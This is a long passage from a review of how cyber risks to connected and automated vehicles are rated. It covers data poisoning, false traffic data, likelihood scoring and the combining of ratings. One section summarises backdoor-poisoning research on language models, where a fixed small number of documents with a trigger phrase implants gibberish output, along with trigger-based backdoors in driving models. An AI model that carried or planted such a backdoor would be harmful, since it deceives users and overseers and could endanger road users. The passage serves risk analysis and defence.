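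A worst-case rating accounts for skilled attackers, but it makes most attacks look alike because so many of them could kill. It can also greatly exaggerate risk if the analyst pairs it with the wrong likelihood. Suppose false GPS signals mislead one in ten of the cars an attacker targets, and one in 100 of the misled cars has a fatal crash. An analyst who rates the impact as a death but the likelihood as one in ten is treating the attack as if one in ten targeted cars had a fatal crash, when the true figure is one in 1,000. It would be better to rate both a typical outcome, such as a wrong turn, and the fatal crash, each with its own likelihood.

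## Measuring impact by experiment and simulation

A measured effect is easier to check and dispute than an expert's rating of "high", even when the expert gives reasons, because others can repeat the experiment or question how the researchers counted. In a July 2026 paper, Lazrag and colleagues apply one kind of poisoning to an object classifier's training data, count how many more objects the classifier misses, and estimate how far the misses would disturb a vehicle's decisions.

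### Poisoning an object classifier

Developers often train perception software on public datasets, which strangers can contribute to. If a dataset is too small, they may enlarge it with synthetic examples from a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples similar to its training data. Some earlier researchers, working mainly with flat images, found that this step cleans poisoned data, because the model tends to reproduce what most examples have in common, and most examples are sound. Lazrag and colleagues wanted to know whether it also works for lidar point clouds.

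Their classifier distinguishes two classes of object. They train it on 1,500 files per class, each holding one object as a set of points, and test it on another 300 per class. The attacker poisons only one class, the target, by deleting half the points at random from some of its files. The labels stay correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. The poisoning rate rises in steps from 0 to 40%, but it is unclear from the paper whether this is a share of the target class (at most 600 files) or of all the training data (at most 1,200).

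In one set-up, the classifier learns from these files directly. In the other, the generative model learns from them first, and the classifier then learns the target class from the synthetic objects. Both set-ups use the same amount of training data and the same clean test files, and the results are averages over five runs. The number of missed objects in the table is calculated from the published success rates.

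| Poisoning rate | Synthetic data | Attack success rate | Target objects newly missed, out of 300 | Impact on vehicle decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 1.2% | 7 | 1% |
| 40% | No | 5.8% | 35 | 4% |
| 10% | Yes | 6.4% | 38 | 5% |
| 20% | Yes | 12% | 72 | 9% |
| 40% | Yes | 17.6% | 106 | 13% |

Synthetic data made the attack more damaging. With it, poisoning 10% of the data did slightly more damage than poisoning 40% did without it. Lazrag and colleagues think the generative model learns the gaps in the poisoned shapes and reproduces them in new objects. They tested only one generative model and one attack, so the result may not hold for others. Random deletion is also a crude attack, and a skilled attacker could presumably do more harm with the same number of files.

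Lazrag and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of target objects that the classifier misses because of the poisoning by the total number of test files, 600. This rate is easy to misread because only 300 of the files are target objects. A rate of 17.6% means that the poisoning made the classifier miss about 106 of those 300, or 35%.

The other results are consistent with this reading. The F1 score, which combines the share of target objects found with the share of detections that are correct, falls to 0.79. A classifier that finds 194 of the 300 objects and raises no false alarms would have the same score, since 2 × 194 / (2 × 194 + 106) ≈ 0.79. If 17.6% were the share of target objects missed, the classifier would have missed only 53, and its score would be about 0.90.

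The success rate also depends on the mix of objects in the test. With 2,700 other objects instead of 300, the same 106 misses would give a rate of only 3.5%.

### From missed objects to vehicle decisions

Lazrag and colleagues use a dependency graph, a diagram of which parts of a system rely on which others, to connect effects on the classifier to effects on the vehicle. Functions such as detecting pedestrians depend on assets such as the sensors and the training dataset. Processes such as preventing accidents, optimising traffic flow and making driving decisions depend on the functions. Each link has a probability that a problem at one end will spread to the other.

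The attack success rate is the initial probability of trouble in the graph, and the software calculates the effect on everything that depends on the training dataset. In the simplest case, it multiplies probabilities. If the probability of trouble in a function is 0.176, and that trouble spreads to driving decisions 75% of the time, the probability of trouble in those decisions is 0.176 × 0.75 ≈ 0.13.

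All five published impacts are about 0.75 times the success rate, allowing for rounding. In this experiment, the graph does little more than rescale the measurement, and the order of the results would be the same without it. The size of the impact depends heavily on the factor of 0.75, which Lazrag and colleagues partly set by hand. They took the links between assets from nuScenes, a large public collection of vehicle sensor recordings, but assigned the links between functions and processes using their own knowledge of vehicles. With links that multiplied to 0.4, the same experiment would give an impact of 7% instead of 13%. Expert judgement still affects the answer, but other people can now see the values chosen and try different ones.

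The impact on decisions also depends on how misses are counted. If the graph started from the 35% of target objects missed, the impact would be about 26%.

The 13% is also debatable as a measure of impact. It is the probability that the attack disturbs decisions, and it doesn't depend on whether the disturbance is needless light braking or a collision with a pedestrian. In a risk score, it probably belongs closer to likelihood.

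A further weakness is that the objects come from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed shapes. Lidar on a road captures only the side of an object that faces the car, with fewer points at greater distances. Deleting points might affect a classifier trained on real scans less, because it would have already seen many incomplete objects, or more, because there would be fewer points to begin with. Lazrag and colleagues say the test is hard to extend because few suitable datasets exist.

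Two other experiments on training-data poisoning do not measure the size of the harm. *Bait and Switch* (2020) concerns a driving model that keeps learning while the car is in use. The attacker alters the surroundings in which the car collects its data, the model learns to rely on the alterations, and the attacker can then use them to make it misbehave. A demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator, showed that this is feasible, which helps in judging the attack's likelihood. The lane-change attack by Wang and colleagues succeeds if it brings the victim's model close to the faulty target. How close it comes shows how much control the attacker has gained, but an analyst would still need to know how the faulty model affects traffic.

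### False data at traffic signals

Most simulations that measure effects on queues and journey times involve falsified live data. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied a signal controller developed with funding from the US Department of Transportation. The controller had cut total delay by 26.6% in earlier tests. In the simulated attack, a single car with a valid certificate reports a false speed and position.

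Chen and colleagues tried every false report the attacker could send and found that the worst raised total delay by 68.1%. Without an attack, delay with the controller was 0.734 times what it was without the controller, so the worst attack raised it to 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 times that level, or 23.4% higher. The 23.4% increase is the relevant figure for a city deciding whether to install the controller, and the 68.1% increase is the relevant one for a city that already relies on it.

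Researchers filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the vehicles and simulated the attack with the same traffic. In the simulation, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the whole approach. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

These are worst cases, and a defence would reduce them. Feng and colleagues, whose attacker had to invent a plausible car, measured a 23.0% increase in average delay for a similar attack, although differences between the simulations may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues traced the 68.1% to roadside computers that were too slow to plan far ahead, which gave the last car to arrive a large influence on the signal plan. Faster computers would weaken that attack. But they also found an attack that works as long as fewer than 95% of vehicles are connected, because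 the controller then has to estimate where the unconnected ones are.

Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol (2020), in *Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, also simulate attacks on signals. They first use a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) to estimate how often an attack would leave a controller unaffected or affect it to a low, medium, high or critical degree. They then simulate the traffic without any false messages, assuming instead that each degree slows it by a fixed amount. A car takes 1.95 seconds to clear an unaffected junction and 19.5 seconds to clear a critically affected one.

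| Simulated signals | Added delay per vehicle with backup sensors | Added delay per vehicle without them |
|---|---|---|
| One junction | 9.8 seconds (15%) | 82 seconds (125%) |
| Network of 25 junctions | 5 seconds (4%) | 23 seconds (17%) |

The assumed probabilities raise the average clearing time by only about 3% with backup sensors and 8 or 9% without them. Most of the added delay must therefore come from queues, which lengthen quickly when a junction is close to capacity. Simulating traffic is useful here because few people would guess that a 9% slowdown could more than double the delay. Comert and colleagues suspect that their simulation of heavy traffic was too short, so the network figures may be too low.

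These results already include likelihood. The 125% is an average over all cases, and the attack does nothing in most of them but has a large effect in the rest. An analyst who multiplied it by a likelihood would count the probability of an effect twice.

*Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) describes the Minnesota simulation mentioned earlier, in which a random number of non-existent vehicles, averaging between one and five, was added to the learning controller's counts. Outside rush hour and without an attack, the controller left fewer cars standing than a fixed timetable did, but it performed steadily worse as the false counts grew. In rush hour, traffic was too heavy for any controller to keep the queues stable, and the false counts made the learning controller perform even worse.

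Stern and Kiani present the effects as charts of stopped vehicles and do not convert them into hours of delay. Their attacker picks the false numbers and the part of the signal cycle at random, so the worst case is probably more severe than their results show.

### Platoons and taxis

Percentage increases can mislead when the baseline is small. Comert and colleagues also simulated four platoons of ten cars. A small falsification of the leading car's speed raised the average delay by 57%, but only from 0.46 to 0.72 seconds per car. By percentage, this attack looks more than three times as harmful as the one on 25 junctions without backup sensors, but that one delays each driver by 23 seconds. A much larger falsification raised the delay to 8.3 seconds per car and forced vehicles to stop. The paper lists that increase only as "≥100%", although the delay was 18 times the normal level.

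*DCA* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures impact as lost revenue. Its simulation of electric taxis in New York produced the 11% loss mentioned earlier. The attack falsifies live data. Compromised charging stations send the taxis false readings of their own battery level, so the batteries accept a slower charge. Drivers are unlikely to notice because charging times already vary widely.

Guo and colleagues found that delaying each charge by ten minutes made queues at the stations 12 minutes longer. The taxis left 8% more requests unserved, and each driver lost about $312 a week. The researchers then added software that looks for unusual charging and sends suspect stations for repair. Even in the best result, each driver still lost $112 a week, and repairs added $36,000 in costs. This suggests that an impact score should include the cost of responding to an attack as well as the remaining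 damage. The revenue figure also leaves out the effect on passengers who could not get a taxi.

### Converting simulated traffic into ratings

Simulations measure impact in units such as seconds, dollars or queue lengths, while a risk matrix uses levels such as "high". In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to convert measurements into levels. They divide the average speed during an attack by the average speed without it, and do the same for the number of vehicles that get through. A ratio of 0.75 or more is negligible, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.25 to 0.5 is major, and anything lower is severe. They adapted the thresholds from a congestion index and describe them as a template that others can adjust. The default thresholds are lenient, since an attack that makes journeys take a third longer still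 counts as negligible.

One example is live-data falsification. A compromised roadside unit on a two-lane motorway sends connected cars false messages that the speed limit has dropped from 70 mph to 50, then 40, then 30, and finally that a lane has closed. With 60% of cars connected, speed over the kilometre within the unit's range falls to 0.58 of normal, which is a moderate impact. Over a 3 km stretch including the approach, speed falls to 0.79 of normal, which is a negligible impact.

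The harm to drivers is almost the same in both cases. If traffic normally moves at 70 mph, a ratio of 0.58 over 1 km adds roughly 23 seconds to a journey, and 0.79 over 3 km adds roughly 25. The rating drops only because the longer stretch includes road that the attack hardly affects. Averaging over a longer period could lower the rating in the same way.

Measuring the total time lost avoids this problem. About 5,000 vehicles would pass during the two simulated hours, and together they would lose about 35 hours to the attack. The lost time from the signal outage in Perrine and colleagues' Austin simulation works out to more than 50,000 hours.

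Wang, Wang and Ban rate false data from roadside units as high impact. The motorway simulation gives some reason to lower that rating for delay, at least for one unit on an open road, but not for safety, because Jayaratne and colleagues did not assess crashes in this example. They also assumed that every connected car obeys the false messages and that human drivers ignore them. Real cars might reject a 30 mph limit on a clear motorway, which would reduce the delay. If some obeyed it and others did not, collisions could result.

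Jayaratne and colleagues use US accident records to estimate the chance of injury or death in a crash from the sudden change in a vehicle's speed on impact. In their example, which involves neither poisoning nor falsification, an attacker takes over a car on a busy motorway and makes it brake hard, and six following cars crash. The paper rates the harm as severe for two of the seven vehicles, major for four and moderate for one, and puts the probability of death in the attacked car at 66%.

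These results do not follow from the paper's own method. Its formula divides the closing speed between the two colliding vehicles according to their weight. When the first car hits the stationary one at 92 km/h, each should change speed by 46 km/h if they weigh the same, but the paper gives 92 for both. At 46 km/h, its injury curves give a chance of death of about 1% in the car behind and 0.3% in the car in front, and both ratings fall to moderate. The paper also rates three of the cars further back one level lower than its own thresholds require for the speeds it lists. An outsider can find such errors because the paper shows its calculations instead of only giving an expert's rating of "severe".

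Where an attack happens can matter as much as its type. *A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment* (Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attacker remotely disabling the engine of one car, which again involves no false data. On a fairly busy motorway, average speed falls from 108 to 85 km/h, which would count as negligible under the 2025 thresholds. When the car stops at a junction with traffic lights, all movement stops within 47 seconds to 8 minutes, depending on the traffic and the car's direction of travel. A single rating for "disabled car" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these locations.

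The motorway simulation produced no collisions, but this is only weak evidence of safety because the simulation used the standard driver model of the traffic simulator SUMO, which originated in research on collision-free driving. Drivers in this model keep a safe distance and react in time, whereas real drivers often do neither.

### From lost accuracy to crashes and hours

None of these studies follows training-data poisoning all the way from a corrupted file to a crash or a traffic jam. The first missing step is from the classifier's accuracy to how long a vehicle overlooks a pedestrian. Suppose a poisoned classifier misses 35% of pedestrians, as in Lazrag and colleagues' worst case, and lidar scans the road ten times a second. If each miss is independent, the chance of overlooking a pedestrian for a whole second is 0.35 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 36,000. If the classifier always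 misses the same 35% of pedestrians, perhaps because their outlines resemble the poisoned examples, the chance is 35%, even though its measured accuracy is the same.

After that, the analyst needs to know whether cameras or radar would detect the pedestrian, how the planning software would respond, and whether the car could still stop. The harm from a poisoned traffic forecast depends instead on how many drivers follow it, which roads they choose, and how soon they notice the resulting jam and turn off.

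| Step | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data cause more missed objects | Measured by Lazrag and colleagues on computer-designed shapes |
| Misses last long enough to matter, and other sensors do not correct them | None |
| The vehicle brakes or steers wrongly | Estimated by Lazrag and colleagues with links set by hand |
| A wrong manoeuvre causes a crash or a queue | Simulated by Jayaratne and colleagues for a car under an attacker's control |
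| A crash causes injuries, or a queue costs time | Injury curves from accident records; traffic simulation |
| The fault affects every vehicle with the same model until somebody corrects it | None |

Researchers have most of the tools needed to fill these gaps. Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, point out that most earlier work covers a single vehicle, junction or stretch of road. They connected CARLA, which simulates a car and its sensors in detail, to a simulator of traffic across a whole network. They used the combined system and related experiments to test five kinds of attack, including false safety messages, altered route guidance and fake taxi bookings. Some disturbances spread from one vehicle to a queue or a fleet. None of the five attacks poisons training data, and the researchers leave systematic checks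 over repeated runs to future work.

A natural next experiment would be to install a poisoned classifier in the simulated car, drive it many times over the same routes, and compare its crashes and delays with those of a car whose classifier was trained on clean data. The runs would have to include rare situations, because a fault that appears once in 36,000 encounters would not show up in a few hundred of them.

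Even that experiment would not measure how long the damage lasts or how far it spreads, and both could matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned model makes each car lose one minute a day through needless braking. If 10,000 cars use the model for 90 days before anybody corrects it, they lose 15,000 hours, over 400 times the loss from the roadside attack on the motorway. A fault that looks trivial in one car can therefore deserve a higher impact rating than a dramatic attack on one stretch of road, but to justify that rating the analyst must know how many cars share the model and how quickly its maker would notice the fault.

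## What likelihood means and how it is estimated

A poisoning attack that could delay drivers by thousands of hours is a small risk if nobody is likely to attempt it. Likelihood is harder to estimate than impact because it depends on attackers, who hide what they are doing. Researchers also disagree on what the term covers. Wang, Wang and Ban use it for both the frequency of an attack and its chance of success once launched, while others mean only one of these.

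### Three probabilities in one rating

For an attack to hurt anyone, somebody has to try it, the attempt has to succeed, and the success has to cause harm. The chance of all three is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, if attempted) × P(harm, if successful)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that somebody will aim a laser at a robotaxi's lidar this year, that the attempt would succeed 80% of the time, and that half of all successes would cause harm. The chance of harm is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. False phone reports to a navigation service might also have a 0.4% chance of causing harm, if there is an 80% chance that somebody will try, the service's filters stop 99% of attempts, and half of all successes cause harm. A single rating would treat these attacks as equal, but the laser estimate could be far too low if attackers became more interested, and the phone estimate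 could be far too low if they found a way past the filters.

The last factor overlaps with impact. An analyst who has already averaged impact over all successful attacks, including the harmless ones, should leave this factor out to avoid counting it twice.

### The levels in two US guides

Wang, Wang and Ban take their three levels from the 2002 guide by NIST, which defines them by the attacker's motive, the attacker's capability and the controls that stand in the way:

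| Level | Attacker | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| High | Highly motivated and sufficiently capable | Ineffective |
| Medium | Motivated and capable | May impede the attack |
| Low | Lacks motive or capability | Or: prevent the attack, or at least significantly impede it |

These levels leave a gap. If an attacker is motivated, but not highly, and no controls impede the attack, the likelihood is neither high nor medium. The low level is very broad. Read strictly, it includes any attack that nobody has a reason to carry out, however easy the attack is.

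The guide is also inconsistent about what its likelihood levels measure. They describe the chance that an attacker could exploit a weakness, which depends on controls, but the section on calculating risk refers to the chance that the attacker will try.

NIST replaced the guide in 2012, twelve years before Wang, Wang and Ban used its levels. The new version, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, splits likelihood into two ratings. The analyst first rates the chance that somebody will start the attack, based on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. The analyst then rates the chance that the attack, once started, will do harm. This second rating covers both whether the attack succeeds and whether it then causes harm. Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high, and a table combines the two into an overall level on the same scale.

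The table gives higher results than multiplication would. For example, it rates a high chance of an attempt combined with a low chance of harm as a moderate likelihood. On the guide's 0-to-100 scale, high is 80 to 95, moderate is 21 to 79 and low is 5 to 20. If these were percentages, the combined chance would be between 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% and 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%, which is low at most. NIST explains in a footnote that its likelihood is a score based on evidence and judgement, not a likelihood in the strict statistical sense. Analysts can use this score to sort attacks, but they should not multiply it by hours of delay to predict a loss.

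NIST gives frequencies for accidents but not for attacks. For example, it defines a moderate likelihood of equipment failure as one to ten failures a year, but a moderate likelihood of attack only as the attacker being "somewhat likely" to start it. Two analysts could agree on that rating while having very different numbers in mind.

The 2012 guide also ties each likelihood to a period, such as the next six months or the next year. Wang, Wang and Ban give no period for their ratings. The period matters particularly for backdoors, because an attacker might poison the data this year and wait three years to use the trigger, so the attack might look harmless in a rating that covers only one year.

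### From knowledge, capability and strategy to a rating

Wang, Wang and Ban define the likelihood levels by motive, capability and controls, but they infer likelihood from the attacker's knowledge, capability and strategy. They list possible motives, such as extortion, cheating toll systems, terrorism and sabotage, and criticise existing research for often failing to explain why anybody would carry out the attacks. However, their procedure does not use motive, so a weak motive does not lower the rating. "Capability" also changes meaning, from the attacker's general ability to the stage at which the attacker can reach the data and how they alter it.

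Wang, Wang and Ban conclude that how an attacker's **knowledge** of the target system affects the likelihood rating depends on the situation. They argue that white-box attacks are more likely to succeed, but that few people will launch them because makers seldom disclose their models and data. Black-box attacks are more practical to launch, but require trial and error.

Their ratings suggest that they give more weight to the chance that an attack succeeds than to the chance that someone attempts it. The four attacks they name as typical white-box attacks are rated high, high, high and medium for likelihood, while the three they name as black-box attacks are rated high, medium and low. This is weak evidence, since there are only seven examples and the entry for traffic estimation and prediction includes one of each type. Under NIST's 2012 table, a white-box attack with a low chance of an attempt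 and a high chance of harm would be moderate, and so would a black-box attack with the opposite ratings, but the analyst would have a record of why each was rated moderate.

Attacks on live data are said to succeed more often than attacks on training data because the attacker has more **capability**, being able to watch the results and adjust. Wang, Wang and Ban give attacks on lidar and attacks on localisation that maps the surroundings as the car moves as two examples with higher success rates. Yet they rate the likelihood of the lidar attack as low and the localisation attack as medium. They note that lidar attackers can only approximate the system, which lowers the chance of success, but do not explain why this outweighs the advantage of attacking live data.

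The other ratings do not fit the claim either. Of the six attacks marked as affecting live decisions only, one has a high likelihood, four medium and one low. Of the three marked as affecting training only, one has a high likelihood and two medium. The claim also leaves out the effort of falsifying live data again for each new victim.

Wang, Wang and Ban also expect changes to feature values to succeed more often than flipped labels, because flipped labels cause obvious errors. This is plausible for an attacker who flips labels at random, but less so for one who uses wrong labels to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until the trigger appears. Staying hidden also matters less to an attacker who wants to cause one crash than to one who wants months of congestion.

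**Strategy** also conflicts with the ratings. In the earlier worked example, the reasoning about optimised false data implies a medium likelihood for attacks on traffic estimation, but the table rates it high.

Wang, Wang and Ban also write that attacks on a whole network "can be extremely costly to conduct", yet they give a high likelihood to two of them, corruption of collected or stored traffic data and attacks on traffic estimation and prediction. The cost probably varies widely within each entry. Creating fake users on a crowdsourced map should be much cheaper than tampering with road sensors across a city. But Wang, Wang and Ban note that services such as Google Maps filter out some false location data, and under the 2002 definitions, a control that may impede a capable attacker makes the likelihood medium.

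### Three attempts to calculate likelihood

The car industry avoids part of the problem by scoring attack feasibility, or how easy an attack is to carry out. Three research groups have tried to calculate likelihood or risk more directly: Sheehan and colleagues (2019), Behfarnia and Eslami, and Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*.

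| Method | Input | Output | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and colleagues | Known software flaws and their severity scores | Risk score | Weaknesses in general software |
| Behfarnia and Eslami | Ratings of individual defences and rules for combining them | Probability | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Chakraborty and Chen | Ratings of ease, stealth and cost | Score of up to 1 | Chance that attackers choose the method |

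Sheehan and colleagues train a Bayesian network on the National Vulnerability Database, a large US catalogue of known software flaws. Wang, Wang and Ban object that the catalogue covers mostly general software, so the network may not reflect real risks to traffic systems. The objection is especially strong for training-data poisoning, because an attacker can send false reports to a traffic service without exploiting a software flaw. The service accepts the reports and learns from them as designed. The catalogue is more relevant when an attacker has to break into a database first, but even then it does not measure how often attackers try to exploit the flaws it lists.

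Behfarnia and Eslami use a Bayesian defence graph, a diagram of how defences combine to detect an attack. In their example, a car checks GPS signals in several ways. One of these is a timing check with two parts, which test when the signals arrive and whether they agree with the car's clock. With the values from one of their two scoring systems, the arrival test detects a false signal with probability 0.57 and the clock test with probability 0.34. The chance that a false signal passes the whole timing check is then:

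| Arrival test | Clock test | Chance of this case | Chance of passing in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 0.57 × 0.34 = 0.194 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Detects | Misses | 0.57 × 0.66 = 0.376 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Misses | Detects | 0.43 × 0.34 = 0.146 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Misses | Misses | 0.43 × 0.66 = 0.284 | 0.995 | 0.282 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **0.317** |

About 32% of false signals would pass. (The paper labels the fourth column as the chance of detection in one place, but the numbers make sense only as the chance that the attack gets through.)

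The calculation assumes that the two tests fail independently, but a skilled attacker who fools one may well fool the other. If every signal that passed the arrival test also passed the clock test, the total would rise to about 44%. The problem grows with the number of defences, so the estimate of less than 0.01% with all six techniques is probably too low. Behfarnia and Eslami tested a related weakness by adding errors to the model. With 10% errors, the six-technique estimate rises to 0.13%, about 17 times higher. Oddly, authentication combined with the timing check then does worse than authentication alone, at 8.2% against 5.8%.

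The inputs are also less reliable than their precision suggests. In their other scoring system, Behfarnia and Eslami rate the arrival test from 0 to 3 on each of the attacker's expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. They treat the total, 7 out of a possible 12, as a 0.58 probability of detection. But rating an attack's difficulty does not measure how often a test detects it. Using this system's values for both tests lowers the share of false signals that pass the timing check from 32% to about 25%.

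The success rate covers only attacks that someone has already launched, so likelihood also depends on the number of attempts. A success rate of 0.01% is reassuring for a car that faces one attempt. But if an attacker could make 10,000 independent attempts to slip a false record into a training set, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, though one record would seldom be enough to poison a model.

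Chakraborty and Chen focus on which method an attacker will choose. They define "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that an attack will be used in real life, so their risk score does not measure impact. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks on vehicle perception and sorted the attacks into eight kinds. These attacks falsify what the sensors detect while the car is driving, so none of them is training-data poisoning.

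Each attack gets a rating for how easy it is to set up, how well it stays hidden and how much it costs. For each criterion, the best rating for the attacker is worth 1, the middle one 2/3 and the worst 1/3. The likelihood score is the product of the three values.

| Attack | Ease | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of a person or car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch stuck on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
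| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected image, laser or infrared light, or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The score usefully separates attacks that work in a laboratory from those that people might carry out. Laser attacks have a high success rate, but Chakraborty and Chen estimate that an attacker would have to spend about $10,000 on bulky equipment that any passer-by could see. This distinction may also explain the apparent contradiction in Wang, Wang and Ban's treatment of lidar, because an attack can have a high success rate and a low likelihood if the rating mostly reflects the chance that somebody will try it.

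The scores are not probabilities. Printed pictures score 1, which as a probability would mean that their use was certain. Chakraborty and Chen call the values subjective and say that a user study is needed to obtain real ones. Small changes to the values can also alter the ranking. If the middle rating were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall below specially shaped objects, which would replace it among the three attacks that the researchers recommend prioritizing. They leave four other factors for future work, including the attacker's knowledge and the attack's success rate. Motive is not among these factors, although few of the people who could put up a picture of a pedestrian would gain anything by making a robotaxi stop.

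### Recorded attacks and access to data

A record of past attacks would be the most direct evidence of how often people attempt them, but most exist only in research. Wang, Wang and Ban write that attacks have already taken place in practice, but several of their examples are tests in which researchers blinded cameras or replayed lidar signals. Their evidence for false GPS signals includes a 2023 *Forbes* article about interference with aircraft navigation in the Middle East. That interference shows that some people have the equipment and the will to falsify GPS signals, but not that they want to attack cars.

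Research papers are a poor substitute for incident data when estimating the likelihood of an attack. Chakraborty and Chen cite a finding that more than 86% of reported attacks on automated vehicles targeted perception, and that about 60% involved cameras. These figures probably reflect what researchers choose to study and are able to test.

Even if no attacks had been recorded, that would set only a loose limit on likelihood. If 1,000 cities each ran a system for a year and none recorded an attack, we could be 95% confident that the annual rate was below about 3 in 1,000 per city, assuming every attack was noticed. If cities noticed only one attack in ten, the limit would be about 3 in 100. Poisoning is particularly likely to go unnoticed because a poisoned model can look like a badly trained one. The limit would also describe only past attackers, and future ones might have more to gain.

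Without incident data, an analyst can at least ask who is able to supply data. Ordinary users can corrupt crowdsourced traffic data and sometimes the data from which a vehicle fleet learns. A carmaker's private recordings are harder to reach, but engineers and outside labelling firms still handle them. Wang, Wang and Ban note that involving several parties can also help the defender, because one of them may notice crude changes. An analyst can therefore use access to roughly rank opportunities for attack, but not to determine whether anyone will take them.

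### How few poisoned samples are enough

The number of samples an attacker must corrupt affects the attack's chance of success and how many people could attempt it. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model. The figure comes from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

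Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. It succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

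In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number also mattered more than the share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

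If a fixed number of corrupted examples were also enough to poison a driving model, many more people could do it. Suppose a carmaker trains a model on a million video clips. An attacker who needs to corrupt 1% of the data has to corrupt 10,000 clips, while one who needs only 250, however large the dataset, might manage it with a single car or as one employee of a labelling firm.

Caution is needed because Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more samples. Making a car ignore one kind of road user is probably harder to teach, because the trigger has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full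 safety training that developers give a finished model. Anand, by contrast, writes that malicious inputs can stay in a system indefinitely.

In a small dataset, 250 poisoned examples would also be a larger share of the data. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks a model that answers questions about driving scenes, using graffiti as one of its triggers. The underlying nuScenes collection has 700 training scenes, so 250 poisoned scenes would be more than a third of them. However, each scene contains many images, and an attacker might need to alter only some.

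Experiments closer to driving mostly report the percentage of data that is poisoned. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts what the car's cameras will see next. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. When the rider approaches, the poisoned model predicts a clear road, and in one example the car continues straight and hits the rider. The attack became substantially more successful as the poisoning rate rose from 2.5% to 5%, while predictions on clean data stayed about as accurate. Raising the rate in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned samples, so this result does not show whether the rate or the number matters.

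*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a study of robots, suggests that the attacker's skill can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data. With 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned, its new method scores 78.2% on the paper's measure of targeted success against models that turn images and instructions into movements. The best earlier method scores 15.5%. In Lazrag and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, randomly deleting points from 40% of the files made the classifier miss only about 12% of the target objects when it learned directly from those files. Analysts therefore cannot estimate likelihood from the poisoning rate alone. They need to know what the attacker wants the model to do, how well the attacker chooses the false data, and how many samples the attacker could realistically supply.

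## Combining impact and likelihood into one ranking

An analyst who rates one attack high for impact and low for likelihood, and another medium for both, still has to decide which is the bigger risk. Wang, Wang and Ban do not combine the two ratings, so each of their results remains a pair of words. Other analysts get a single ranking by multiplying the ratings, looking up each pair in a table, or averaging several ratings. All three methods depend on a judgement about how much weight to give impact relative to likelihood, which analysts can easily make without noticing.

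### Expected loss

Multiplication comes from the idea of expected loss:

expected loss = probability × loss

Perrine and colleagues estimated that disabling 26 signals in Austin would cost $750,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that this year there is a 10% chance of such an attack and a 50% chance that false reports to a navigation service will cause jams costing $120,000. The expected losses are $75,000 and $60,000, so the signal attack is the bigger risk even though it is only a fifth as likely. Because both figures are in dollars per year, the city can also add them or compare them with the price of a defence.

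Multiplying an impact rating by a likelihood rating can replace the expected-loss calculation only if the ratings are proportional to the real quantities. If high impact scores 3 and low impact scores 1, a high-impact attack must do three times as much harm. Attacks that share a level get the same number, so they must be about equally harmful or equally likely. Both ratings must also describe the same event, such as a fatal crash rather than any crash. If only the order matters, the scores can be a little looser. For example, both could be square roots of the real values, because their product would then be the square root of the expected loss, which gives the same order. An analyst cannot compress only one scale, because that could change the order.

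Real scales often fail the first condition. Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, a form for scoring an organisation's risks, gives 1 point to a "rare" event (a chance below 1%) and 5 points to a "very likely" event (a chance above 99%). The very likely event is at least 99 times as probable, but it counts only five times as much.

### Choosing numbers for words

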